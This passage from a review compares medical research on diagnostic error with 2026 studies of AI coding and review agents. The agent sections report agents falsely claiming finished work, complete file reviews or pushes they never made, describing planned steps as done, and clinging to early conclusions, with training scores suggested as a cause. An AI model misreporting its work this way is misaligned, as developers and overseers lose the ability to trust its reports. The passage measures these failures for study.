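| Cases like the earlier ones, without reflection | 2.03 | 1.55 |
| The same look-alike cases, after reflection | 2.31 | 2.03 |

The second-year residents did worse on the look-alike cases than on other cases, and gave a diagnosis from the first round twice as often for them. Reflection recovered most of the lost accuracy. The first-year residents did better on the look-alike cases than on other cases, but reflection helped them too. They improved without having shown any bias, which makes it less likely that reflection works only by correcting bias.

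The experiment can't show that the lists caused the improvement, because everyone reflected on cases they had already diagnosed and no comparison group simply reread the cases. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* raises the same doubt about another of Mamede's experiments, in which residents improved on complex cases, because the benefit may have come from less bias or just from more time.

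In a later experiment, *Think Twice* (Mamede, Hautz and colleagues, 2020), doctors reconsidered initial diagnoses of difficult cases while searching for different kinds of evidence. Accuracy improved whichever kind they searched for. The particular headings may therefore matter less than going back to the case with a definite diagnosis to question, and a column for contrary evidence may not be what makes reflection work.

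Other researchers have found no benefit. In *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students* (Lambe, Hevey and Kelly, 2018), 186 fourth- and fifth-year students diagnosed invented cases either on first impressions or after a short or long version of guided reflection. Neither version made them more accurate. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes students who did worse under conditions that helped residents. This is likely because reflection helps doctors use knowledge they already have. A student who does not know that heart failure can raise the pressure in the neck veins will not list that sign as absent, however carefully the form is worded.

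On balance, the studies favour reflection. *Interventions to improve diagnostic decision making*, a systematic review of 44 studies with 4,380 participants, pooled the results on guided reflection and found an effect of 0.38 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.23 to 0.52). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who reflects would score higher than about 65% of those who don't, compared with 50% if reflection had no benefit.

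### Warnings about bias and advice to slow down

An alternative to changing the format or procedure is to teach doctors about anchoring, premature closure and similar errors, so that they can catch themselves. Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues (2014), in *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning*, tested this on medical students at McMaster University. In a 90-minute seminar, 145 students learned about availability bias and the tendency to stop searching after finding one abnormality. They practised on cases, received feedback and learned to watch for these errors in their own reasoning. Another 46 students had the time for private study.

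All the students took a computer-based examination more than three weeks later. On cases with two abnormalities, such as an X-ray showing both a broken bone in the hand and a dislocated finger, 52% of the trained students and 48% of the others searched for the second one. On cases with an uncommon diagnosis that resembled a common one, 45% of each group got the diagnosis right.

In the most informative cases, which had only one abnormality, 64% of the trained students and 77% of the others reported a second one that did not exist. Students were at least as likely to report a second abnormality when it was absent as when it was present, so some who got the two-abnormality cases right may simply have expected a second one. The advice to keep looking is sensible, but it doesn't include a rule for when to stop.

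The study was too small to rule out a modest benefit. It had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 20 percentage points, and most of the differences it found slightly favoured the trained students. Sherbino and colleagues also assigned students by rotation, not at random. The first eight groups received the seminar and the next three did not.

Other general warnings have done no better. O'Sullivan and Schofield, in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, ran a randomised trial of SLOW, a mnemonic for slowing down and checking for specific biases, with participants ranging from students to senior doctors. The SLOW group did not differ significantly from the control group, according to *Content-Specific Checklists*, a table of checklist studies from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. In *The etiology of diagnostic errors* (Norman, Sherbino and Dore, 2014),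 residents told to be "careful, thorough, and reflective" took 30% longer over each case than residents told to answer as quickly as possible, and were no more accurate.

Asking people to reconsider a diagnosis also seems to help little. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes an experiment in which trainees benefited minimally from a chance to reflect on their diagnosis and revise it. In *Think Twice*, however, returning to the case did help. The doctors in that study had difficult cases and had to carry out a search, which may be why they gained more than the trainees, who were free to confirm their first answer and move on.

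Norman (2016) concludes in *The Causes of Errors in Clinical Reasoning* that teaching doctors to recognise biases does not reduce errors, while helping them reorganise their knowledge has small but consistent benefits. He co-wrote both the McMaster studies, so he is not a neutral judge, but others had reached similar conclusions. In his 2026 reply to the student experiment on premature closure, Norman cites a 2012 review by Graber and colleagues for the statement that little evidence shows such teaching reduces diagnostic errors. Graber's earlier work had attributed most errors to faulty reasoning, so he had no obvious reason to play down a remedy for it. Norman also quotes Kahneman, whose research inspired much of the teaching about bias, as writing that "little can be achieved without a considerable investment of effort".

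The failure is less surprising because Zwaan's physicians agreed little about the biases in other people's reasoning. Students have the harder task of spotting errors in their own reasoning before they know how the case will end.

### Checklists about the case

A content-specific checklist names things to consider for a particular kind of case, such as the diseases that cause chest pain or the parts of a heart tracing to inspect. AHRQ lists four studies that tested this kind of checklist on its own.

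| Checklist | Users | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reading heart tracings | Cardiology fellows | 0.39 errors on average with the checklist, 1.04 without |
| Examining the heart | Internal medicine residents | Accuracy rose from 46% to 51% |
| Reading chest X-rays | Medical students | 50.1% accuracy with the checklist, 41.9% without |
| Possible diagnoses | Primary care doctors | No significant difference |

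The checklist for examining the heart helped residents only if they could gather more information while using it. A resident who reads "listen for a murmur" after leaving the bedside has to rely on memory or guess.

Two experiments compared checklists of this kind with general ones. In a 2013 experiment by Shimizu and colleagues, a list of possible diagnoses made medical students more accurate than intuition alone, especially on difficult cases, while a general checklist about bias had no significant effect. In 2019, Sibbald and colleagues ran a similar comparison with residents and cardiology fellows reading heart tracings, and neither checklist made a significant difference. An earlier heart-tracing checklist by Sibbald's group, however, had cut errors by more than half. Specific prompts therefore seem to work better than general warnings, but not reliably.

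The advantage of specific prompts makes sense if many errors occur because doctors lack knowledge or fail to recall it. A list that includes "pulmonary embolism" can help both a doctor who never learned that a clot can cause breathlessness and one who just didn't think of it. But a list doesn't help with diseases it omits, and may give false reassurance about them.

*Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (Staal and colleagues, 2022) seems to give the most recent pooled estimate. It covers 29 controlled experiments, with 2,732 participants, on tools that doctors or students could use at work, and excludes tools designed for teaching. The results varied a great deal. After removing three studies that had trained people with the tool beforehand, the average improvement was 0.20 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.10 to 0.29). By the same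 arithmetic as before, the average person with a tool would do better than about 58% of people without one.

Staal and colleagues call this improvement small but clinically important, and suggest that hospitals could use such tools routinely. They could not identify any factor that made a tool work better, so their analysis does not confirm the advantage of case-specific prompts. The evidence for that advantage comes from a handful of experiments, most of them small. In the procedures that worked, the user had a particular diagnosis or finding to check and could still consult the evidence. A warning about bias gives the user nothing specific to check, and a SOAP note written at the end of the day often comes too late. But no experiment has varied these features one at a time.

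Most of this research also took place away from patients. The primary care study, by Ely and Graber, was the only one in AHRQ's list to test a checklist in actual clinical work, and it found no significant difference.

Few emergency doctors would have time to write three lists for every possible diagnosis of every patient. In an editorial quoted by Reuters Health's *More seasoned doctors may make more diagnostic errors* (2010), Pauker and Wong objected that Mamede's experiment ignored the extra time, and argued that doctors must use reflection selectively. They acknowledged that nobody had explained how to tell when a useful mental shortcut has become a harmful bias. Selective reflection would miss cases in which a doctor is confident but wrong, because the doctor would see no reason to review them.

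A hospital can instead select cases for reflection based on an event, such as readmission. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes hospital doctors who used a guided reflection tool each time they reviewed a readmitted patient. They changed how they planned discharges, and the 30-day readmission rate fell and stayed lower.

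## How far do agents' reports match their logs?

Agents often report work they did not do or results they did not check. To compare clinical notes with visits, researchers had to send observers or hidden recorders into the room. Agents' logs already exist, so researchers can check thousands of reports against them afterwards. Several 2026 studies have done this, almost entirely with agents that write software or review files.

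### How often agents overclaim

An overclaim is a statement in a report that asserts more than the agent's own record supports. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) looked for overclaims in SWE-chat, a public collection of developers' sessions with coding agents on their own projects. They drew 500 sessions at random, took one report from each session that had one, and excluded messages that did not clearly describe the agent's work, which left 435 reports. One author compared each report with the conversation and tool results that came before it, and another checked the verdicts.

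Of the reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one overclaim, and 100 contained more than one. The share of individual claims that were overclaims is lower. The accuracy scores published for FaithDetector, a checking program the researchers built, imply that it was roughly 480 of 2,356, or about one in five.

Yang and colleagues counted a claim as an overclaim only if it conflicted with the records or went beyond them in some way they could identify. The lack of a test was not enough. Claims that the records could not settle did not count as overclaims either, so the true share may be higher. But the developers had all chosen to publish their sessions, and companies with private code may use agents differently. The researchers present the figure as a description of their sample, not an estimate for coding agents in general.

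In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) found a lower rate by counting only false claims of completion. They asked coding agents to build or improve other agents to a customer's written requirements, and found such claims in nine of the 61 final reports they checked. The records contradicted none of the reports that admitted partial failure. In 13 of 33 projects that added features to existing agents, the resulting agent also reported outcomes that its own logs or stored data contradicted. One declared its run complete even though four of its five required kinds of output were empty.

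### The database repair

In one of Yang's cases, a developer's program kept failing because its database had no tables. The agent added calls to a routine that creates them and wrote that this "ensures tables exist" before other parts of the program look for them.

The developer restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent re-examined the routine only after the developer objected. The routine read the setup instructions in chunks and discarded every chunk because each began with a comment, a note for human readers that a database ignores, so it created no tables.

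The agent had added the calls, so a report limited to that edit would have been accurate. It inferred "Tables exist" from the edit but worded it as though it had seen the tables. The agent could have restarted the server and listed the database's tables, which would have shown that the repair had failed.

Such mistakes take time to sort out. In the cases where Yang and colleagues could trace what happened next, developers sent an average of 4.3 further messages about the problem. The agent's recorded responses and commands took an average of 12.71 minutes, though they took under six minutes in half the cases. Developers expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of their messages in these cases, compared with 17.90% in a sample from other sessions. Some of that dissatisfaction was probably with the broken software rather than the agent's report.

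### Four kinds of discrepancy

The database case comes from a separate set of 339 claims. A developer had challenged each claim, and the agent had then admitted or corrected the problem. Yang and colleagues sorted the claims into four categories.

| Category | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | The agent reported that the number of pending tasks had gone from 6 to 14. It had added four, and the directory listing showed ten. |
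| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | The agent reported that its fix was "deployed and healthy". The health check had tested an older version. |
| Overstated success | 235 (69.3%) | The agent reported "Done" after sending its changes to the wrong copy of the project. |
| Faulty explanations | 42 (12.4%) | The agent explained a missing message by stating that a program never prints it in trial mode. The developer had a trial run that printed it. |

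Some claims belong to more than one category, so the shares add up to more than 100%. The shares may also differ from those among all overclaims, because a developer soon notices a page that still doesn't work but may never recount the pending tasks or question a plausible explanation.

Most misreported observations are false observations. For example, the directory listing contained the right number, but the agent wrote down a different one. Misattributed evidence also produces false observations, because the agent attaches a genuine result to something else. One of the AI scribes made a similar error when it listed a temperature taken at home among the clinic's measurements. Misreported observations and misattributed evidence together make up at most 73 of the 339 claims, or about a fifth.

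Most overstatements of success are inferences stated as observations. In 110 claims, the agent reported that the work was complete or correct throughout when some required part was missing. For example, a developer wanted a page's text boxes replaced with a dropdown menu. The agent changed one form, confirmed that the program still built, and wrote "All changes are in place", although other controls on the page still used text boxes. In 71 claims, the agent said the software would handle a condition under which it failed. One agent raised a service's default limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see everything, but the page's requests still set a limit of 100.

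The database repair is one of 56 claims in which the agent treated an intermediate step as proof of the final result. Another agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program, and the plugin started in 19 milliseconds. The agent assured the developer that the plugin would start normally, but it hung with the real program.

Faulty explanations are inferences about causes and rules. In one case, an audio player produced no sound, and an assessment the agent had delegated suggested that one component *might* not be receiving audio. In its final report, the agent stated as fact that the component "doesn't carry audio data", although no test had isolated it as the cause. American hospital coders do much the same when they record "probable pneumonia" as pneumonia.

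The categories do not exactly match the distinction between observation and inference. One agent ran a program that checks code for errors, but kept only the lines of output containing the word "Checked". That left one line, "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." The agent reported "All clean", and a later check found a formatting error. Yang and colleagues class this as a misreported observation. But "All clean" was an inference, and the agent could have made the same mistake after copying the line perfectly, because the line shows that the check ran and does not rule out errors.

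### Reviews that skip files

It is often easier to check whether an agent looked at a file than whether its repair worked. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference by asking agents to review a collection of files, write a one-page brief and report how they scoped the review. The five tasks included a security audit of 100 files of billing software and a review of 240 mathematical proofs. Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the tasks, leaving 1,140 runs. Even the largest collection would have fitted in the context window of any of the eight proprietary models, so those models had room to read every file.

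A file counted as "touched" if a tool result contained at least one line that appears in that file and nowhere else in the collection. Suppose 40 of a billing file's 60 lines appear in no other file. If a search prints one of those 40 lines, the agent has touched the file. If the agent sees only the file's name, or a line that other files share, it has not. The calculation also includes anything read by subagents, which are agents that another agent assigns part of a task.

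This measure is generous because one line is enough, yet agents left at least one file untouched in 774 of the 1,140 runs (67.9%). A language model then sorted the reports from those runs by what they disclosed.

| What the agent reported | Runs | Share of incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted that the review was incomplete | 152 | 19.6% |
| Did not mention the gap | 213 | 27.5% |
| Claimed a complete review | 409 | 52.8% |

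Smyth and colleagues call a report misleading if it doesn't mention the gap or if it claims a complete review. By that definition, 80.4% of the incomplete runs produced misleading reports. The share ranged from 59.0% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna.

The definition combines two faults. An agent that claims to have read a file whose contents never reached it has reported a false observation, like a doctor who documents an examination that did not happen. An agent that doesn't mention a gap in what it read has written nothing false about its coverage, but a reader who asked how the agent scoped the review could easily assume it was complete. Models differ in which fault they commit more often. Claude Opus 5 never left a gap unmentioned, but it claimed a complete review in 36 of its 61 incomplete runs. Grok-4.6, from xAI, made that claim in 8 of its 82 incomplete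 runs and left the gap unmentioned in 54.

The study may also miss some false claims of complete reading. Among the runs that touched every file, 17.8% read fewer than half of the lines that appeared in only one file. The study did not count a report from one of these runs as misleading, even if the agent claimed to have read everything in full.

The researchers planted defects in the files, such as a fraud alarm with its response switched off. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, 1.8 times the 32.4% missed by agents that touched every file. Agents that admitted a gap in their review missed the most, 76.8%, but their readers would know to look further.

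These rates do not show that a false claim makes a review worse. The tasks differed in difficulty, and agents missed defects mainly because they had not seen all the relevant lines. They reported 83.2% of defects when they had, and only 1.8% when they had not.

In some runs, an agent read the defect and still missed it. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single proof with a faulty step and asked it to approve the proof if it was sound. When the model approved the proof, it restated the step in its correct form without mentioning the change. It also said that every step had a justification, although the faulty step was the only one without one. The students who expected Cushing's disease made a similar mistake when they described a boy with mumps as having a moon-shaped face. In both cases, the observer seems to have reported a familiar pattern instead of what was there, although Smyth and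 colleagues offer this as an interpretation they did not test.

The 67.9% figure should not be generalised to everyday work. The researchers designed the collections to demand thorough reading, partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also tested the tasks mainly on Claude Opus while developing them, which may have affected how that model compares with others.

### Delegating the reading

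An obvious remedy is to divide the files among subagents. Smyth and colleagues tested this in a separate experiment of 1,200 runs with six models and the same five tasks. They required subagents in half the runs and prohibited them in the rest.

| Result | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
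| Runs that left a file untouched | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
| Misleading reports among those runs | 80.7% | 93.8% |

Delegation made the reviews better. It also reduced the total number of misleading reports from 276 to 183, because fewer reviews were incomplete. But when a review was still incomplete, the agent was less likely to say so.

That last change does not necessarily mean that delegation makes agents less honest. The reviews that stayed incomplete with subagents may have had smaller gaps, which are easier to overlook. The main agent may also be unaware of a gap, because it typically receives only a summary from each subagent. If a subagent writes "I reviewed all 50 files", the main agent should attribute that claim to the subagent, as a careful doctor attributes an earlier asthma diagnosis to the patient who mentioned it.

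According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledged in its system card for Claude Opus 5, a document about the model's tests and risks, that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

### What a summary leaves out

A report can also mislead through what it omits. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured omission in SWE-chat, the collection that Yang's team used, so the two studies are not independent evidence. Of the 5,851 sessions, 82.9% used a single product, Anthropic's Claude Code. The researchers matched each claim in a report to at most one action in the log, then calculated:

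omission = 1 − (logged actions that a claim refers to ÷ all logged actions)

Suppose the agent from the earlier example, which had to fix the tax on discounted orders, reads two files, edits one and rereads it. That makes four actions. It then reports, "I read the code, edited the tax function and ran the tests." The claims about reading and editing each match a different action, and the claim about the tests matches none. Omission is 1 − 2 ÷ 4, or 0.5. The false claim about the tests doesn't affect the result, because omission measures only how much of the log is missing from the report.

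Across the 5,115 sessions with both a usable report and a log, average omission was 0.906, meaning that reports mentioned about one action in eleven. Much of this omission is due to reports being short relative to sessions. A typical session had 59 actions, and a typical report made four claims. Each claim can match only one action, so omission for such a report is at least 0.93, even if its claims are honest and well chosen.

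An agent's report can leave out actions without being faulty. A report that listed all 59 actions would be as long as the log, and a developer who wants to know whether the tax is right does not need a list of every file the agent opened. Doctors leave things out of their notes for the same reason. An omission does harm when it changes what the reader would conclude, as when an agent reports a test run that passed but not the later one that failed. The formula gives that failed run the same weight as an unimportant search. The omission rate was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where a developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so it is weak evidence that something went wrong.

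The measure does show how little a reader can learn about the process from a report. In a related test, a language model saw only the report and tried to list the kinds of action the agent had taken. It averaged 0.20 on a scale where 1 is a perfect reconstruction. The model was told not to add steps merely because a competent agent would probably have taken them, so a reader who guessed might do better.

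The researchers also compared individual claims with the log by hand. In one session the agent reported, "Pushed changes to remote", meaning it had sent its edits to a shared copy of the project. The log contained no push command and ended with a check of which files had changed. In another, the agent reported creating a pull request (a proposal to merge changes) but had only inspected existing test results and files. Both reports are false observations about the agent's own actions, as the log shows. Other reports gave totals, such as 62 new tests, that the researchers could neither confirm nor refute from the log.

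Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that the agent may have believed it had reached the state it described and "narrated as though the reaching had been observed". They give no reliable rate for such claims, because the model that judged most of them disagreed too often with a human reader.

### Reports that resemble the plan

If agents sometimes report what they meant to do, their reports should look more like their plans when the work departs from those plans. To test this, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich reduced the plan, the log and the report to sequences of six action types, including reading, writing and running a command. They compared sequences by their longest common subsequence (LCS), the largest number of steps that appear in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. They then defined two measures:

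divergence = 1 − LCS(plan, log) ÷ steps in the plan

repair = LCS(report, plan) ÷ steps in the report − LCS(report, log) ÷ steps in the report

Divergence is 0 when the agent carried out every planned step in order, and 1 when it carried out none. Repair is positive when the report fits the plan better than it fits the log, and negative when it fits the log better.

Suppose the agent fixing the tax bug had planned to read, write and then run the tests. Its log shows read, read, write, read. Two of the three planned steps appear in the log in order, so divergence is 1 − 2 ÷ 3, or 0.33. Its report implies read, write and run, which matches all three planned steps but only two steps in the log, so repair is 3 ÷ 3 − 2 ÷ 3, or 0.33. If the agent had left the tests out of its report, both comparisons would have given 2 ÷ 2 and repair would have been 0.

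In the 2,327 sessions with a plan, a log and a report, the median repair was 0, so reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the log. But repair rose with divergence (correlation 0.55), and where agents had departed furthest from their plans, their reports tended to resemble the plan more than the log.

Part of this pattern follows from the formulas. When divergence is 0, the log contains every planned step in order, so no report can match the plan better than it matches the log, and repair cannot be positive. Positive values become possible as divergence grows. The researchers found almost the same relationship after adjusting for the lengths of the three records, but that adjustment does not remove this limit.

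The action types are also broad. Running tests and running a search can both count as running a command, so if an agent searched the test files but reported running them, its report could still appear to match its log. The researchers do not treat repair as evidence of intent, or as proof that a report is wrong about the outcome. The result is consistent with agents reporting planned steps as completed, as the AI scribes did when they recorded a planned heart tracing as done. The hand-checked claims are stronger evidence of this, although there are far fewer of them.

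### Training and system cards

Smyth and colleagues suspect that training encourages overclaiming. Developers train agents partly by scoring their attempts at tasks. If the scorer reads the final report but cannot check the work behind it, an agent that claims a complete review may score better than one that admits a gap. Alternatively, agents may nearly always have finished the work they reported in training, so that the scores never distinguished finishing a task from claiming to have finished it. Smyth and colleagues did not test either explanation.

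They do cite a case that fits the scoring explanation. OpenAI attributed false claims by an earlier model, o3, about its own actions to scoring that rewarded attempts that looked successful. It responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The three GPT-5.6 models that Smyth and colleagues tested came out after that change, yet gave misleading reports in 93.6% of incomplete runs. The training may still have helped with impossible tasks, but a long, feasible review differs because the agent could have finished the work and has no obvious obstacle to report.

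Anthropic and OpenAI now look for false completion claims before they release a model. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in its system cards for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours the company found in coding work.

A system card's overall risk rating is a poor guide to how accurately a model reports its work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates the model's alignment risk as very low, but that rating covers much more than reporting. In the file-review study, the same model falsely claimed a complete review in 48 of 100 runs.

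Newer models have since replaced the ones in that study. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says testers found these models communicate more clearly than earlier versions, but a clear report can still be false. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in which Astra drew about half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. That count combines many kinds of misbehaviour, so false completion claims could have fallen by more than half or hardly at all.

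## Do agents hold on to early conclusions?

Agents often stick to an early conclusion or plan even after their record contains reason to change it. The clearest experimental evidence comes from cases where an agent's own earlier writing conflicts with its log. The cause is harder to establish, because "anchoring" and "premature closure" are terms from research on people, and several studies apply them to models whose behaviour has other plausible explanations.

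### Early answers in conversations

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a model learns the details of a task gradually. They split complete instructions for six kinds of task, including programming and arithmetic, into pieces. A second language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn.

In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, but two melt every 15 minutes. The model is told about the melting last, and if it answers before then, it will probably say three hours. Eight snowballs melt each hour, so Jay gains only 12 an hour and needs five hours. A model that keeps its first answer will be wrong even though it ends up with all the facts.

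The 15 models averaged 90% when they received the whole instruction at once and 65% when they received it in pieces. Their best attempts got only slightly worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts grew much wider. Laban and colleagues conclude that models guess at missing details, offer a full solution too early and then rely on it too much.

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the drop in models' performance in multi-turn conversations to a misunderstanding between user and model, not a lack of ability, and describes a method that reduces the drop. For example, a model might treat the first message as a request for an immediate answer when the user intends to add details. That would explain why models answer early, but not why they keep the answer once the details arrive.

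*Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) reviews some evidence on that point. In one experiment, researchers could sometimes remove all of a model's earlier replies from a conversation without making the later ones worse. Other researchers found that models struggle to correct themselves without outside feedback, but can often fix an error once someone tells them where it is. So a model may have the knowledge to correct an early answer and still not use it, as researchers suspect of some doctors.

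### Early diagnoses

A similar experiment in medicine shows how easily a score can exaggerate anchoring. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) gave 32 models 20 invented cases of blood cancer. Each case had three rounds, from the first clinic visit to the final laboratory work. In each round the model could request information one item at a time before committing to a diagnosis.

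| Diagnosis in round 1 | Fully correct in round 3 | Not fully correct in round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully correct (307) | 151 (49.2%) | 156 (50.8%) |
| Not fully correct (323) | 111 (34.4%) | 212 (65.6%) |

Braitsch and colleagues describe the 65.6% figure as pronounced anchoring. But about half of the diagnoses that started out correct also ended up wrong, so a poor start explains only part of the failure.

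Later rounds also required more detailed answers. The name of a disease could be enough in round 1, but round 3 required details such as its genetic subtype. In one case, models correctly diagnosed a bone marrow disorder, then correctly changed the diagnosis to acute myeloid leukaemia when new results arrived. They lost marks for not giving the full classification, and the study counted this as a deterioration, even though the models had not anchored on their first diagnosis. Across all cases, completely wrong diagnoses fell from 17.0% in round 1 to 11.6% in round 3.

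Braitsch and colleagues acknowledge that the models mostly identified the right disease, but say the models anchored on a level of detail. Premature closure may be a better description. Models made an average of 7.5 requests in round 1 but only 1.8 in round 3, when they obtained just 25.7% of the available information. Models that obtained more of it tended to be more accurate (correlation 0.69).

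That still doesn't show why the models stopped asking questions. They may have settled on a diagnosis, but the researchers also suggest that long conversations degrade performance, and that models train mostly on cases that include all the information. Another model searched the written reasoning for errors such as anchoring and premature closure, and found at least one in only 8.8% of the evaluations.

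Models also differed widely in how often they corrected their initial diagnoses. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six of those that were not fully correct, while Qwen3 Next 80B corrected one of 14.

### Solutions that agents saw and did not use

In the cancer cases, models missed information they had not requested. Agents can also miss information already in front of them. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) placed the complete solution to each task where the agent was likely to find it.

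The researchers used three existing collections of tasks. Terminal-Bench contains command-line tasks, and SWE-Bench Verified contains real software bugs. For both, they put a file called "solution.sh" in the agent's working folder. AppWorld contains everyday tasks such as sending messages, and there they added a command whose description included the phrase "returns the complete solution to this task".

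Each agent attempted every task ten times. An agent counted as having seen the solution if a tool result showed the file's name or the command. It counted as having used the solution if it then issued a command that referred to the solution, even just to read the file. When an agent saw the solution but did not use it, another model read the agent's reasoning over the next three turns and classified its response.

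| Model and tasks | Saw the solution | Used it | Of those that saw it but did not use it: never mentioned it | Mentioned it but did not plan to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, Terminal-Bench | 81.2% | 37.1% | 50.0% | 44.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b, SWE-Bench | 98.2% | 17.4% | 96.8% | 0.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b, AppWorld | 97.5% | 0.5% | 78.3% | 21.0% |
| GLM-4.7, Terminal-Bench | 78.6% | 49.9% | 75.7% | 19.5% |
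| GLM-4.7, SWE-Bench | 53.4% | 5.9% | 98.5% | 0.5% |
| GLM-4.7, AppWorld | 100.0% | 0.3% | 99.6% | 0.2% |

In most of these runs the agent carried on as if it had never seen the solution. In one AppWorld run, gpt-oss-120b had to message some of the user's friends. It listed the available apps, including one called "solution", and went straight to the phone app.

Agents could also respond in three other ways. They said they preferred their own approach for at most 4.9% of the unused solutions in any row, and planned to look at the solution but never did for at most 3.1%. They never rejected a solution as a possible trap.

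The agents were able to use the solutions. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b found and ran the file in 95% of runs when the researchers told it to. Without that direction, the rate of use was 23% with a basic prompt and 37% with a standing instruction to investigate every file. It rose to 53% when the researchers also waited until the file appeared and then asked whether anything the agent had observed might be relevant.

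The file's name had little effect on how often agents used the solution, but more reasoning increased use. On Terminal-Bench, use rose from 11% at gpt-oss-120b's lowest reasoning setting to 37% at its highest. Engländer and colleagues take this as evidence that agents were not deliberately avoiding the solution. It does not rule out avoidance, because models do not write down everything that affects their actions. A low rate of use is also not always a fault, since a developer may prefer an agent that leaves an answer key alone.

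The result looks like premature closure, but Engländer and colleagues did not measure whether the agents had reached a conclusion before seeing the solution. The agents may just have been following a routine. The researchers suspect that training encourages this, because tool results in training rarely give the agent a reason to change its plan. Unlike the medical students who misdiagnosed the man with cirrhosis, these agents were hardly swayed by a prominent detail.

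### Written reasoning that overrides the log

To show that an earlier conclusion is steering an agent, researchers have to change the conclusion and keep the evidence the same. *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) did this with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B.

The agent had to move every unlocked log file to an archive without touching a locked one. It knew at the start which files were locked. From time to time, it received a message that a file's lock had switched, but the message didn't include the lock's new state. For example, if a file started locked and its lock switched once, the agent had to work out that the file was unlocked. The full history stayed in the prompt, so the agent always had the information it needed.

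In one experiment, the researchers made pairs of histories that differed only in whether a certain file was locked. The model wrote its reasoning for each history. The researchers then swapped the reasoning between the two histories and recorded the agent's next command.

With its own reasoning, Qwen3-8B did not move the locked file in any of the 114 pairs. When that reasoning was replaced with the reasoning written for the unlocked version, it moved the locked file in 43 pairs, almost as many as the 45 in which it moved the file when the reasoning matched the history. Changing only the history while keeping the reasoning fixed changed the agent's decision to move the file in at most two pairs. Qwen3.5-9B behaved similarly, moving the locked file in 41 of 104 pairs after the same replacement.

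The agent seemed to follow the plan in the reasoning more than any single fact. When the researchers edited only the statements about whether the file was locked, the decision changed in just one pair. So correcting a false observation in an agent's reasoning may not change its next action if the conclusion remains.

When the lock had switched since the start, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 39 of 122 pairs with swapped reasoning, compared with 4 with its own. The swap made little difference for Qwen3.5-9B, which moved the locked file in 12 of 303 pairs with swapped reasoning and 7 with its own.

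It is usually sensible for an agent to follow its own reasoning, and these agents broke the rule far less often when they reasoned before each command. The swap also used text that the agent would not have written for that history. The result shows how much an agent can depend on its reasoning, but not how often that reasoning is wrong in ordinary work.

### Carry-forward in agents

Another experiment by Mouseli and Moayedi more closely resembles the way old findings persist in clinical notes. They chose moments when the agent had correctly written that a file was unlocked, then announced that its lock had switched. The file was now locked, so the agent's note was out of date.

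When Qwen3-8B had to act without fresh reasoning, it moved the locked file in 31 of 75 cases with its earlier notes still in the prompt, and in 10 when the researchers removed the notes but left the history. The breathless man's crackles mislead in the same way when a colleague copies them from Monday's note into Wednesday's, because an old observation looks current even though something has happened since that could have changed it.

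Unlike the doctor, who has to examine the patient again, the agent already had the announcement in its prompt. Fresh reasoning helped the agent take account of it, but Qwen3-8B still moved the locked file in 21 of the 75 cases with its notes in place. In all 21, the same file's lock had switched earlier in the run, so the agent may have confused the new announcement with an old one. In a repeat of the test, errors fell from 26 to 13 when the researchers numbered each announcement by the command it followed.

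Removing all old notes would not be a good solution, because correct notes can prevent errors. Keeping a note that correctly described a file as locked reduced Qwen3-8B's moves of that file from 19 to 3. Keeping the full reasoning also reduced errors in longer runs. Copied text in clinical notes involves the same trade-off.

These were small models from one developer, doing an artificial task with a complete history. Larger agents often run for so long that the software has to replace earlier parts of the conversation with a summary (compaction). If the summary includes a mistaken conclusion but omits the evidence against it, the agent cannot notice the conflict without going back to the original log. Mouseli and Moayedi suggest that retained reasoning may matter more in such cases, but they did not test this.

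### Models that took a real environment for a simulation

A September 2026 assessment by Anthropic describes the same kind of error in much longer runs. The company examined cybersecurity tests in which Claude models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected to the real internet.

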